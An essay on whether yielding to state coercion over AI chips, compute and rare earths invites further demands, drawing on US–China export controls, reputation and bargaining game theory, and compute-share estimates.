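# Whether Yielding to State Coercion over AI Chips and Compute Invites More Coercion

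## What coercion over chips and compute is, and what the question asks

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Advanced chips in data centres supply most of it, and very few firms can make those chips. Governments use access to chips, and to materials that manufacturers need, to pressure others. The United States limits which chips China may buy. China limits exports of rare earths, metals that go into magnets, electronics and weapons. Both also press smaller states and private companies. Anyone under such pressure must decide whether to give way. A common warning is that a party that gives way once will soon face another demand. This may be right, but it is vague about who will make the next demand, how large it will be, and what counts as giving way.

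### Why chips can be withheld

A threat not to sell a product has force only if the buyer cannot get it elsewhere. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives the example of the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds to print circuits on silicon. The threat to keep these machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China can neither buy nor build a close substitute.

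Advanced chips pass this test at several stages of production. The credit insurer Atradius names three companies on which AI hardware depends most: Nvidia in the United States, which leads in design; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips; and ASML. There are other bottlenecks. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chip supply chain constraints* that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to a processor. These companies used only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, which suggests that memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips that year more than processors did.

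American firms are strong at many of these points. When Washington brought in sweeping controls in October 2022, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identified four American chokepoints: chip designs, the software for designing chips, the equipment for making them, and the components of that equipment. Some of this leverage continues after a sale, because chip factories need the equipment maker's staff on site for repairs and advice. A government that forbids this service can slow a factory that already owns its machines. But TSMC and ASML are not American, so Washington cannot close off the whole chain without help from other governments or a rule that reaches foreign companies.

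### Export controls and rare earths as instruments

An export control forbids the sale of a product abroad or requires a government licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods and technologies, along with an Entity List of foreign organisations that sellers may supply only under licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) contrasts two policies for reviewing licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal, and some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, a seller that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. In January 2026 BIS moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Federal Register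 (2026) sets out the conditions, one of which limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. An administration can thus tighten or loosen controls gradually and without new legislation, which makes licences convenient for bargaining.

The controls would be easy to evade if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The Wire China's history of the policy recounts that after the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers argued that goods shipped from elsewhere were not American exports. The US government responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends its jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology or equipment. TSMC could then no longer sell freely to Huawei, although it made its chips in Taiwan.

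Companies can also get around technical limits by modifying their chips. The 2022 rules covered chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia cut the exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China until BIS controlled those as well in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

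A customer can also rent a chip without receiving it. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centres are, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), noted that Washington now also treats remote access to certain AI models as a controlled release, although three Commerce Department advisory opinions had held that using cloud software remotely, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export.

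The research firm Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* that strict enforcement combined with an end to H200 licences would give the United States about twelve times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of about six times as much.

China has comparable leverage through its hold on rare earths. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China refined 91% of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024. It also made 94% of one main type of permanent magnet, up from around half in 2005. When Beijing began to require licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut or suspend production, the agency reports in *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

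In October 2025 Beijing announced a second, much broader set of controls, which it later suspended. These required licences for goods made outside China if they contained traces of certain Chinese rare earths. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that translated *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), singles out semiconductor and AI devices among the goods affected. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that it never covered the April licensing, which remains in force. Beijing, like Washington, can therefore adjust the pressure while keeping its ability to impose controls.

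### Coercion, and what counts as a concession

Coercion means getting a party to act, or not to act, by threatening to make it worse off. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which doesn't require the other side's consent. Coercion leaves the decision to the target, so it needs assurance as well as a threat: the target must believe it can avoid the harm by complying. A target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to yield.

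Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, a threat meant to stop the target from starting something, and compellence, a threat meant to make the target do something or stop what it is already doing. If Beijing warned that any new American chip control would halt magnet licences, that would be deterrence. If it withheld the licences until Washington lifted existing controls, that would be compellence. Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory* that the two differ in timing, since a deterrer punishes if the target acts, whereas a compeller usually keeps punishing until the target acts. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies that puts the success rate of compellence at only about 35%.

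Not every export control is coercive in this sense. The think tank's analysis of the October 2022 rules describes an effort to keep China from having advanced AI computing at all. On that reading, Beijing could do nothing to have the rules lifted, so they were closer to brute force than to a threat. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, told The Wire China that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". Under the second Trump administration, they did become leverage in trade talks. The same control can therefore begin as denial and become coercion once a government sets conditions for removing it.

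Governments use the word more loosely, and each side tends to call the other's controls coercion and its own defence. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, described China's October 2025 measures as "economic coercion on every country in the world", The Washington Times (2025) reported. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), called them legitimate and pointed to the military uses of the metals. A year later, BIS (2026) presented its rule on remote access to compute as a protection of national security, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion", Xinhua (2026) reported. These labels are therefore poor evidence of whether a measure is coercive. A better test is whether the measure comes with a demand, and whether meeting that demand would end the harm.

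The same care is needed with "yielding". A concession is something the target gives up because of a threat, whether or not it gets something in return. In a trade, by contrast, the target gives something up because of what the other side offers. Clayton and colleagues express the difference through what economists call a participation constraint. In simplified notation, let *A* be the target's payoff if it complies, before counting the cost *k* of what the other side demands, and let *B* be its payoff if it refuses. The target complies only if

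*A* − *k* ≥ *B*.

An offer raises *A* and a threat lowers *B*, so either one widens the gap between them. That gap is the most anyone can demand before the target is better off refusing. A target may also change its policy for its own reasons, in which case it would have done so without a threat or an offer.

These distinctions are hard to apply to real cases. In July 2025 BIS dropped a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. This looks like a trade if the baseline is the day before the deal. But neither restriction existed at the start of the year, and measured from then, each government was only withdrawing a harm it had recently imposed, and each could be said to have yielded to the other. Motives are also hard to determine. When Japan joined the American controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, its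 main aim, according to Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo, was to keep China from developing AI for military use. Yet Suzuki also told The Wire China that Tokyo could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States. Both accounts may be true, in which case no one can say with confidence how much of the decision was a concession.

### Three questions and three relationships

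Asking whether yielding "invites more coercion" means asking whether the same coercer comes back, whether others who saw it succeed try the same, and whether the demands grow. The answers may differ. For example, a coercer might return every year for the same modest favour, or it might never return while two other governments adopt its method. The precedent effect, meaning the rise in later demands *caused* by having yielded, is what matters in each case.

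The main difficulty is showing that a concession caused the demand that followed. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2025 that China pressed for more advanced technology as foreign firms complied with its earlier requirements. After Washington approved the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip, for instance, Beijing reportedly pressed for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. This pattern fits the warning that yielding invites more coercion. But China had good reason to want that memory anyway, and might have pressed just as hard for it if Washington had refused the sale.

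The same doubt applies to imitation. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, shows that China's October 2025 controls included versions of American rules on foreign-made goods and on affiliates of companies on export-control lists. China could have borrowed those rules even if no one had ever yielded to the American ones.

The answers may also depend on who is coercing whom. The United States and China are rivals, and each can hurt the other. When a stronger state presses its partners, as Washington did to get the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers, the partners have less to threaten with, but the stronger state may not want to damage the friendship. A government can tax and regulate its own companies, so it need not rely on threats at all. Even so, a company may keep quiet about a demand it believes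 is unlawful. The 25% charge that Washington attached to H200 sales is legally doubtful, but the Congressional Research Service noted in 2026 that the chip sellers might have little interest in challenging it, because they could lose their licences if they won in court.

Targets that hope to discourage further demands can take two broad approaches. Deterrence by resistance means being willing and able to refuse, so that the coercer expects to gain nothing. A country that has stockpiled enough magnets to last through a cut-off is practising it. Conditional deterrence means tying rewards and penalties to the coercer's conduct, for example by granting a concession that lapses if the coercer makes a new demand. These are working terms, and usage varies; Biddle complains that scholars of coercion do not use consistent definitions. Resistance in this sense overlaps with the older idea of deterrence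 by denial, which means convincing an adversary that its attempt will fail.

There are three positions on whether yielding invites more coercion. Some hold that it does, because it shows that the target will give in, or because what the target hands over leaves the coercer better able to press the next demand. Others reply that it need not, because a coercer may want one particular thing and stop when it has it. They add that refusing may harm the target more than giving that thing up. The third view is that the answer depends on the terms of the concession, including how much the target gives up, whether it can reverse the concession, and what the coercer stands to lose by asking again.

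## The case that yielding invites more: it shows weakness

The oldest argument against yielding is that giving in to one demand may bring another, because it shows that the target will give in. Outsiders cannot directly observe a party's resolve, which is how much it will endure rather than give in, so they judge it by what the party has done before. Their judgment is the party's reputation for resolve. According to this argument, a concession damages that reputation, and coercers then ask for more.

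### From Athens to the Cold War

In Thucydides's history of the Peloponnesian War, the Athenian leader Pericles urges his city to reject a Spartan ultimatum: "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand". He argues that the Spartans would attribute a concession to fear, whereas a firm refusal would teach them to treat Athenians as equals. In the sixteenth century, Machiavelli similarly argued that those who see a state yield to a threat "will not stop there, but will seek to extort further concessions", and that the state's own supporters will cool towards it because they think it weak. Daniel Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) quotes both passages but defends yielding for states with many challengers and limited means. Machiavelli also limited his warning to states with a single enemy.

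Pericles worried about what Sparta would do next to Athens. During the Cold War, the argument was extended to places far from the original dispute. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling wrote that American threats were interdependent: Washington had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe it would react in another. He gave a deliberately absurd example in which the United States let the Soviet Union take California. It could not then persuade Soviet leaders that Oregon or Florida was any different. If it fought for Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", since the first concession had implied that Texas was available. Schelling thought it would be bad if Europeans or Asians considered Americans cowardly, but far worse if Soviet leaders did.

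Schelling did not think that every place mattered as much as California. A country can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things, and if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small territory, it would "cheapen the currency". What a government loses by conceding also depends on what it has claimed before. The Berlin Wall embarrassed Washington more because people had expected it to act. By the same reasoning, a government loses more reputation by bargaining away a chip control it has described as essential to national security than one it has always treated as negotiable. Washington has mostly described its chip controls as essential.

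A coercer can also avoid a clear test of resolve by advancing in small steps. Schelling gives the example of a child told to stay out of the water, who sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, with no single step worth a quarrel. Such "salami tactics" work well against chip controls because the rules set numerical limits, such as a number of gigabytes per second or a cap on exports at half the volume American customers receive. A demand to raise that cap to 55% would hardly seem worth a trade war, nor would a demand for another five points. One remedy Schelling describes is to react severely now and then to a small trespass, so that nobody can be sure which step is safe.

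### Why refusal unravels, and how doubt restores it

Game theorists had trouble deriving this argument, even though it sounds obvious. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Once the rival has opened, a price war would hurt both sides, and the chain would earn more by sharing the market. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals anyway, to frighten off the rest.

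Suppose instead that a government has five chip controls and expects five successive demands to lift them, one for each control. Refusing any demand would do it more harm than losing the control, and everybody knows this. When the fifth demand comes, there is no later challenger to deter, so the government yields. Refusing the fourth would be worthwhile only if it discouraged the fifth challenger. But the fifth challenger knows the government will yield in the last round and will come regardless, so the government yields to the fourth demand too. The same reasoning applies to the third demand, then the second and the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a challenger who had watched the government refuse every earlier demand would expect it to yield to the next, because refusing would still do it more harm than yielding. Selten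 called this clash between the logic and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

The unravelling starts from a last round that everyone can foresee, and governments rarely know of one. Without a known last round, a reputation for resolve is possible, but there is no reason to expect one. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the challenges could go on forever and the target cares enough about the future, it can be rational for the target to refuse every time and for challengers to stay away. But it can be equally rational for the target to yield every time and for challengers to keep coming, and the same is true of countless patterns in between.

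The result is much firmer when challengers are unsure how much the target would lose by refusing. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's fixed number of rounds but let challengers suspect that the target might be "strong", meaning that it would rather refuse than yield even if no other demand were coming. A strong target always refuses, so a target that yields reveals that it is weak, and every later challenger will then make a demand. A weak target can avoid this by refusing as a strong one would, and while many rounds remain, it gains more than it loses by doing so.

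Even a slight suspicion that the target is strong can deter challengers when many rounds remain. Suppose a challenger gains half a unit if the target yields and loses half a unit if it refuses. The last challenger stays away if it thinks the chance of facing a strong target is above one half. The challenger before it stays away if that chance is above one quarter, because a weak target might also refuse, to protect its reputation. The threshold halves with each additional round remaining, to one eighth with three rounds left and 1 in 1,024 with ten. A suspicion of one in a thousand is therefore enough to keep challengers away until the last few rounds.

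Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different kind of doubt. Their target certainly dislikes refusing, but challengers think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always refusing. In one calculation, challengers get at least three quarters as much from staying away as from a successful challenge. If the target refuses every time, it faces at most four challenges when challengers initially put that chance at about one in a thousand, and at most nine when they put it at one in a million, however many potential challengers there are.

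The party making the demand need not be the one in doubt. In another of their examples, the first challenger knows that the target dislikes refusing, and the target knows that the challenger knows. The target still refuses, because it cannot tell whether the second challenger also knows. So even if Beijing knew exactly how much a magnet shortage would hurt American carmakers, Washington might still gain by refusing, as long as some other government was unsure.

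Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation is powerful in their model because a single concession destroys it for good. They also suspect that the right choice of initial doubt could make such a model produce almost any behaviour, and they note that game theory gives no basis for choosing that doubt. Their result shows that Pericles's warning is coherent, but whether it is true of a particular government depends on what others already believed about that government.

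### Two challengers, with numbers

The effect of those prior beliefs is easiest to see in a benchmark that Treisman built with only two challengers. Applied to chips, the target is a government with an export control, and each challenger in turn can live with the control or threaten harm unless the target lifts it. Let *t* be the value of keeping the control, which is also what the control costs a challenger that lives with it. Let *k* be the cost of enduring the threat if the target refuses, and suppose that both sides bear it. A strong target that refuses keeps the benefit of the control. A weak one endures the harm and loses the benefit anyway, perhaps because it cannot enforce the control under pressure. With *t* = 10 and *k* = 6, each encounter has these payoffs:

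| Outcome | Strong target | Weak target | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger lives with the control | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Target yields | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses | 4 | −6 | −16 against a strong target, −6 against a weak one |

The second encounter is the last, so nobody in it is building a reputation. A strong target refuses, since 4 is better than 0, and a weak one yields, since 0 is better than −6. Let *q* be the second challenger's belief, after watching the first encounter, that the target is strong. If it makes a demand, it expects to lose *t* + *k* with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. If it holds back, it loses *t* for certain. It therefore holds back if

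*q*(*t* + *k*) ≥ *t*, or *q* ≥ *t*/(*t* + *k*) = 10/16 = 0.625.

Suppose that both challengers start with a belief of 0.7 that the target is strong. If strong and weak targets both refuse the first demand, the second challenger learns nothing from a refusal and its belief stays at 0.7. This is above 0.625, so it holds back. A weak target that refuses therefore loses 6 in the first encounter and gains 10 in the second, for a total of 4. If it yields, it exposes itself as weak, the second challenger makes its demand, and the total is 0, so the weak target does better by refusing. The first challenger can work this out and expects either type to refuse. It would lose 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 6 = 13 on average by making a demand, so it prefers to live with the control and lose 10. Neither challenger makes a demand.

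A starting belief of 0.25 gives a different result. If weak targets always refused, a refusal would leave the belief at 0.25, the second challenger would come anyway, and the weak target would have suffered for nothing. If weak targets never refused, a refusal would prove strength and scare off the second challenger, and then a weak target would gain by refusing. Neither pattern can last, so the weak target has to refuse some of the time. Let *r* be the probability that it does. After seeing a refusal, the second challenger revises its belief to

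*q* = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75*r*).

The weak target will sometimes refuse and sometimes yield only if the second challenger is undecided, which requires *q*, the probability that a target that refuses is strong, to be 0.625. This means that a weak target refuses with probability *r* = 0.2. Out of 100 such targets, all 25 strong ones and 15 of the 75 weak ones refuse, so 25 of the 40 that refuse are strong, or 62.5%.

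The second challenger's behaviour must also leave the weak target indifferent between yielding and refusing. After a concession the challenger always makes a demand, because only weak targets yield. After a refusal it must hold back 60% of the time, so that the weak target expects −6 + 0.6 × 10 = 0, the same as it gets by yielding. The chance of a second demand is therefore 100% after yielding and 40% after refusing, and this difference of 60 percentage points is the precedent effect. Yielding can thus invite more coercion without being a mistake, because the weak target's expected gain from deterring a second demand would only have offset its loss from refusing the first.

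In the benchmark, a reputation can also protect only some controls. With a starting belief of 0.7 and *k* = 6, a weak target refuses reliably only if *t* is between 6 and 14. Below 6, even a strong target would rather yield than endure the threat. Above 14, the control hurts the second challenger so much that a 70% chance of meeting a strong target no longer deters it. At *t* = 30, it would hold back only if it believed that chance was at least 83%. If this carries over to chips, a record of refusing gives the least protection to the controls a rival most wants lifted, which are likely to be those on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

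### Whether the next demand is larger

Both challengers in the benchmark want the same thing, whereas Pericles predicted that yielding would bring a greater demand. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue that a coercer that asks for more gains more if the target accepts, but runs a higher risk of refusal. In their account, targets with less resolve accept a given demand and those with more refuse it, so later coercers ask more of targets that accepted than of targets that refused.

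Here, "more" means a larger next demand than the coercer would make after a refusal. Suppose a coercer can inflict a loss on the target of anywhere from 0 to 10, and considers every value equally likely. The target considers only the current demand and accepts if it would lose less by complying than by refusing. The coercer loses nothing if the target refuses. Its best opening demand is 5, which the target accepts half the time. If the target accepts, the coercer learns that the threatened loss is greater than 5, and its best second demand is 5 again, this time with no risk of refusal. If the target refuses, the threatened loss must be less than 5, and the best second demand falls to 2.5.

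The second demand is twice as large after yielding as it would have been after refusing, even though demands have not grown from one round to the next. Growth requires another cause, which could be that the coercer began with a cautious request to test the target or that the first concession made the coercer stronger. Rising demands are therefore weak evidence of a reputation effect, and steady demands are not evidence against one.

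### Whether chips meet the conditions

Milgrom and Roberts expect reputations to form where people are unsure of each other's options or motives and either deal with each other repeatedly in related circumstances or can observe each other's past dealings with others. For a reputation to form in coercion over chips, the target's resolve must be in real doubt, later demands must resemble the first, and whoever makes them must be able to see how the target responded before.

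A target's resolve is certainly in doubt. Outsiders can estimate what a cut-off of magnets costs an economy, since carmakers report their stoppages. They find it harder to judge how much a government values a chip control, because its own officials may disagree and a new administration may see it differently. Within about three years, Washington went from using its controls for denial to using them as leverage in trade talks. But in the models a target is either strong or weak throughout, which may not be true with chips. A government that yields because its manufacturers have run out of magnets reveals a shortage. Once it has built up stocks, it might refuse the same demand, and a coercer that understood this would not count on the earlier concession. A change of government could also make that concession a weaker guide to future conduct, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found statistically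 that the effects of past conduct outlast changes of leader.

How similar one demand is to the next depends on who makes the second. China asked Washington to loosen the same body of rules for both the H20 chip and high-bandwidth memory, and had the same means of pressure each time, so a concession on one is fair evidence about the other. A third country can learn much less from that concession about how Washington would answer its own threats, because the cost *k* depends on the coercer as well as the target, and no other state has China's hold on rare earths. The value of the control also differs between cases. A government might stop restricting a chip that it expects its rival to make soon, but keep restricting the machines that make chips.

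Coercers sometimes draw such parallels too freely. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo recount that before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister inferred from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would bargain over a colonial question rather than use force. Britain sent a task force, so its earlier concessions were a poor guide to what it would do, but they had still helped to invite the challenge. A state's concessions may therefore invite later challenges even if it never meant to set a precedent.

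The coercer may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson examined a target and a single challenger that meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is strong. This becomes a game of chicken. In each round a weak player will probably hold out in the hope that the other is about to give in, so both sides can suffer losses for a long time even if both are weak. A challenger that comes only once has no reputation to defend and gives up more easily. Washington and Beijing are much closer to the repeated case. Either may be right that it would lose respect by yielding, but the other has the same reason not to back down, so a refusal is likely to bring a long and damaging contest before it deters anything.

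Export rules are public, so any government could read the conditions when Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 chip, but outsiders could not tell why it had done so. The change might have been a concession to Beijing, a favour to Nvidia or a way to collect a 25% charge on the sales. An observer who believed either of the last two would learn nothing about American resolve. The July 2025 exchange over chip-design software and magnets is just as ambiguous.

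Such ambiguity protects a target better against onlookers than against the coercer, which knows what it threatened and what it asked for in private. Even the coercer may not know whether the target would have changed its policy anyway. Governments have long taken advantage of this ambiguity. Treisman notes that all the great powers have regularly offered secret concessions. But private refusals are equally hard to see. If Washington turns down a demand for advanced memory in a closed meeting, it may gain some respect in Beijing, but other governments won't learn that they can refuse.

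## The case that yielding invites more: it strengthens the coercer

The second argument against yielding is that if the chips a government releases make the recipient stronger, the recipient can press its next demand harder, whatever anyone believes about the government's resolve. A government can disguise its reasons for yielding to protect its reputation, but those reasons hardly matter to this argument, since a chip computes just as fast whether Washington licenses it under threat or as a favour to Nvidia.

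This argument is narrower than the one about reputation. Anyone who hears of a concession may think the target is weak, but only those who get the compute can use it. This argument therefore gives reason to expect the same coercer to return, but much less reason to expect imitators.

### A model of bargaining over power

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out how such bargaining ends. His main example is territory, which a state can both enjoy and use to build up its army. Powell (2006) later traced preventive wars and first strikes to the same basic mechanism, and cited Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis as an example of bargaining over future power.

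In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every round. The coercer holds a share *x* and the target holds the rest. Each round the coercer announces a new division, and the target either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight has everything from then on, and fighting reduces the target's payoff once by *c*, whether it wins or loses. The coercer wins with probability *p*(*x*), which depends on the share it held before its latest demand, because it has not yet had time to turn the new gain into strength. The discount factor δ is what a unit in the next round is worth today. With δ = 0.9, one unit in every round for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10.

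Both sides know all of this. The target can see that a concession will weaken its hand in the next round, and the coercer cannot bind itself not to ask again. Yet the target will accept a small enough demand, because fighting is costly. Let *x*₀ be the coercer's share now and *x*₁ its share after the concession. A risk-neutral target, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, is just willing to yield when

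(1 − *p*(*x*₀))/(1 − δ) − *c* = (1 − *x*₁) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*₁))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The left side is the value of fighting at once. On the right, the target keeps 1 − *x*₁ this round and then faces the coercer again at different odds. The term in square brackets is the value of fighting next round. The target can expect no more than that, because the coercer will again demand as much as it can without provoking a fight.

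The simplest assumption is *p*(*x*) = *x*, so that a state with 60% of the resources wins 60% of the time. The condition then reduces to

*x*₁ = *x*₀ + *c*(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, the coercer's share grows by 0.01 each round. At an even split, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the target. Yielding 0.01 leaves it with 0.49 now and 0.9 × (4.9 − 1) = 3.51 from later rounds, also a total of 4. So it yields, and in the next round it faces the same choice with slightly less. In the model, this continues until the target has lost everything.

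These are salami tactics, and the model helps to explain why each concession is small. If the division had no effect on power and the coercer always had a one-half chance of winning a fight, the coercer could take 0.1 in the first round and would never get any more. Because the division does affect power, the target will give up only a tenth as much at a time. The target bargains harder in every round because it looks ahead, but after ten rounds it has lost the same 0.1 and is still losing. The concessions are larger if fighting does the target more damage and smaller if the target cares more about the future. At δ = 0.95, they would be a quarter of the size.

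### Where the demands stop

Now suppose resources matter less for winning, with *p*(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.5*x* over the middle range. From an even split, the first demand raises the coercer's share to about 0.518 and the second to about 0.535. Each later demand gains less, and the share settles at 0.7. At that point the coercer would win only 60% of fights. The target expects 3 from fighting (0.4 × 10 − 1) and 3 from keeping its 30% forever (0.3 × 10), so it would fight over any further loss.

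Fearon's formula also applies to a steeper relationship, such as *p*(*x*) = 2*x* − 0.5 over the middle range. The table compares the three cases, all starting from an even split with δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1.

| Coercer's chance of winning | First gain | Later gains | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 + 0.5*x* | 0.018 | Each about 9% smaller | Coercer holds 0.7 |
| *x* | 0.010 | All the same size | Target loses everything |
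| 2*x* − 0.5 | 0.005 | Each about 5% larger at first | Target loses everything |

The first demand is smallest where the danger is greatest, because a target that stands to lose a lot of power will only give up a little at a time. The coercer that eventually stops at 0.7 is ahead of the one in the middle row for the first fifteen rounds. A small first demand is therefore no reason for a target to feel safe, and even a long record of demands might not show which situation it is in.

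The outcome depends on whether the target loses strength faster than it loses resources. If *p* is flat, it doesn't, and the target becomes more willing to fight as it gives ground, because it has less to lose and still has a fair chance of winning. If *p* is steep, each concession reduces its chances so much that the next demand is harder to resist. The outcome then also depends on the starting point. In the bottom row, a coercer that began with less than 0.4 would have to appease the target and would itself end up with almost nothing.

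Fearon shows that the contrast between the steep and flat cases holds under many bargaining procedures, provided that either side can always choose to fight and, in the steep case, that the initial division is unequal enough. But the endless creep at *p*(*x*) = *x* happens because only the coercer makes offers, and a different procedure could produce almost any result.

All this assumes that power shifts smoothly. Suppose instead that the coercer holds half and would win 70% of fights, but that any further gain would raise this to 90%, as taking a mountain pass might. Let a fight cost each side 1. The coercer expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from fighting and only 5 from keeping its half, so it will not accept the current division. The target expects 2 from fighting now. If it gives up even a little, it keeps just under 0.5 this round and then faces odds at which a fight is worth nothing, so it fights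 now. Both would have preferred a permanent division that gave the coercer between 60% and 80%, but the target has no reason to believe that the coercer would stop there.

A fight can break out for a similar reason when the disputed object can be handed over only in whole pieces. A patient target may prefer fighting a dissatisfied coercer to giving up even the smallest piece. Many chip controls can be loosened by degrees, but a single machine for printing circuits can't be divided.

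*Salami Tactics* (2021), which compares two cases of territorial expansion 200 years apart, lists five conditions that make small, repeated grabs attractive: retaliation would hurt the state that retaliates, reversal is unlikely, the gains are easy to seize, the expanding state can calm fears about what it will take next, and further gains remain. Some of these conditions hold for chips. American retaliation could lead to a shortage of magnets that would hurt the United States, and each new generation of chips gives the coercer something more to demand. The likelihood of reversal is harder to judge, because Washington cannot recall a chip that it has let Nvidia sell, but it can stop a data centre from renting one out.

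### How far concessions could shift the balance of compute

The model can be applied to chips with Beijing as the coercer, a magnet cut-off as its threat, and *x* as China's share of the two countries' compute. A fight would be a full rupture in trade. This would eliminate neither country, but Fearon reports very similar results when a fight only produces a new division and the bargaining goes on. More compute could help China in such a rupture, since a stock of chips would soften the effect of an American cut-off and better AI might strengthen its industry or armed forces. The mechanism also works against Beijing, because American manufacturers can stockpile any magnets it releases, which would weaken Beijing's next threat.

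How much *x* could move is the subject of two scenarios that Rhodium Group published in December 2026. Both compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms use American compute remotely, through the large US cloud companies. In the strict one, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly China can expand its own chip production:

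| US compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Chinese chip production expands slowly | Chinese chip production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

China would have roughly a quarter of the two countries' combined compute if the United States had 3 times as much as China, a sixth if it had 5 times as much and an eighteenth if it had 17 times as much. The softer policy would therefore triple China's share, from an eighteenth to a sixth, if Chinese factories do badly, and raise it from a sixth to a quarter if they do well. The concession matters in both cases, but China would have about the same share with good factories and no American help as with poor factories and plenty of help. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing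 to either.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tighter controls, sees larger effects. It estimated that the January 2026 rule on the H200 could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China's own factories could produce that year. Actual sales could fall well short of that. IFP separately calculated that approving Nvidia's more advanced B30A would cut the American advantage in computing power to less than four times. If other American companies also sold comparable chips as freely as possible, China would move slightly ahead.

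But licensed sales are only one way that China gets American chips. In October 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese AI companies rented about 24% of their compute from data centres abroad and got another 22% from smuggled chips, as reported in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). If the trend before Washington restricted rentals that November had continued, China's total compute would have risen from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, with the rented part growing from 1 million to 2.8 million.

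Nobody knows the true amounts. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the rented compute between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. On smuggling, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If IFP is roughly right, nearly half of China's compute came through channels that Washington had left open or failed to police. A coercer can grow stronger this way without anyone yielding to it, and if its demands then increased, that would not be evidence that concessions caused the increase.

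### Whether a lead in compute is decisive

The slope of *p* is harder to estimate than *x*, and much of the American debate is in effect about that slope. Rhodium traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. AI companies have used their models for parts of this work for years. Rhodium describes full self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human help, as not yet possible but perhaps near. The AI company Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before then, and that delay could give China the lead. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, see self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI, with gradual effects.

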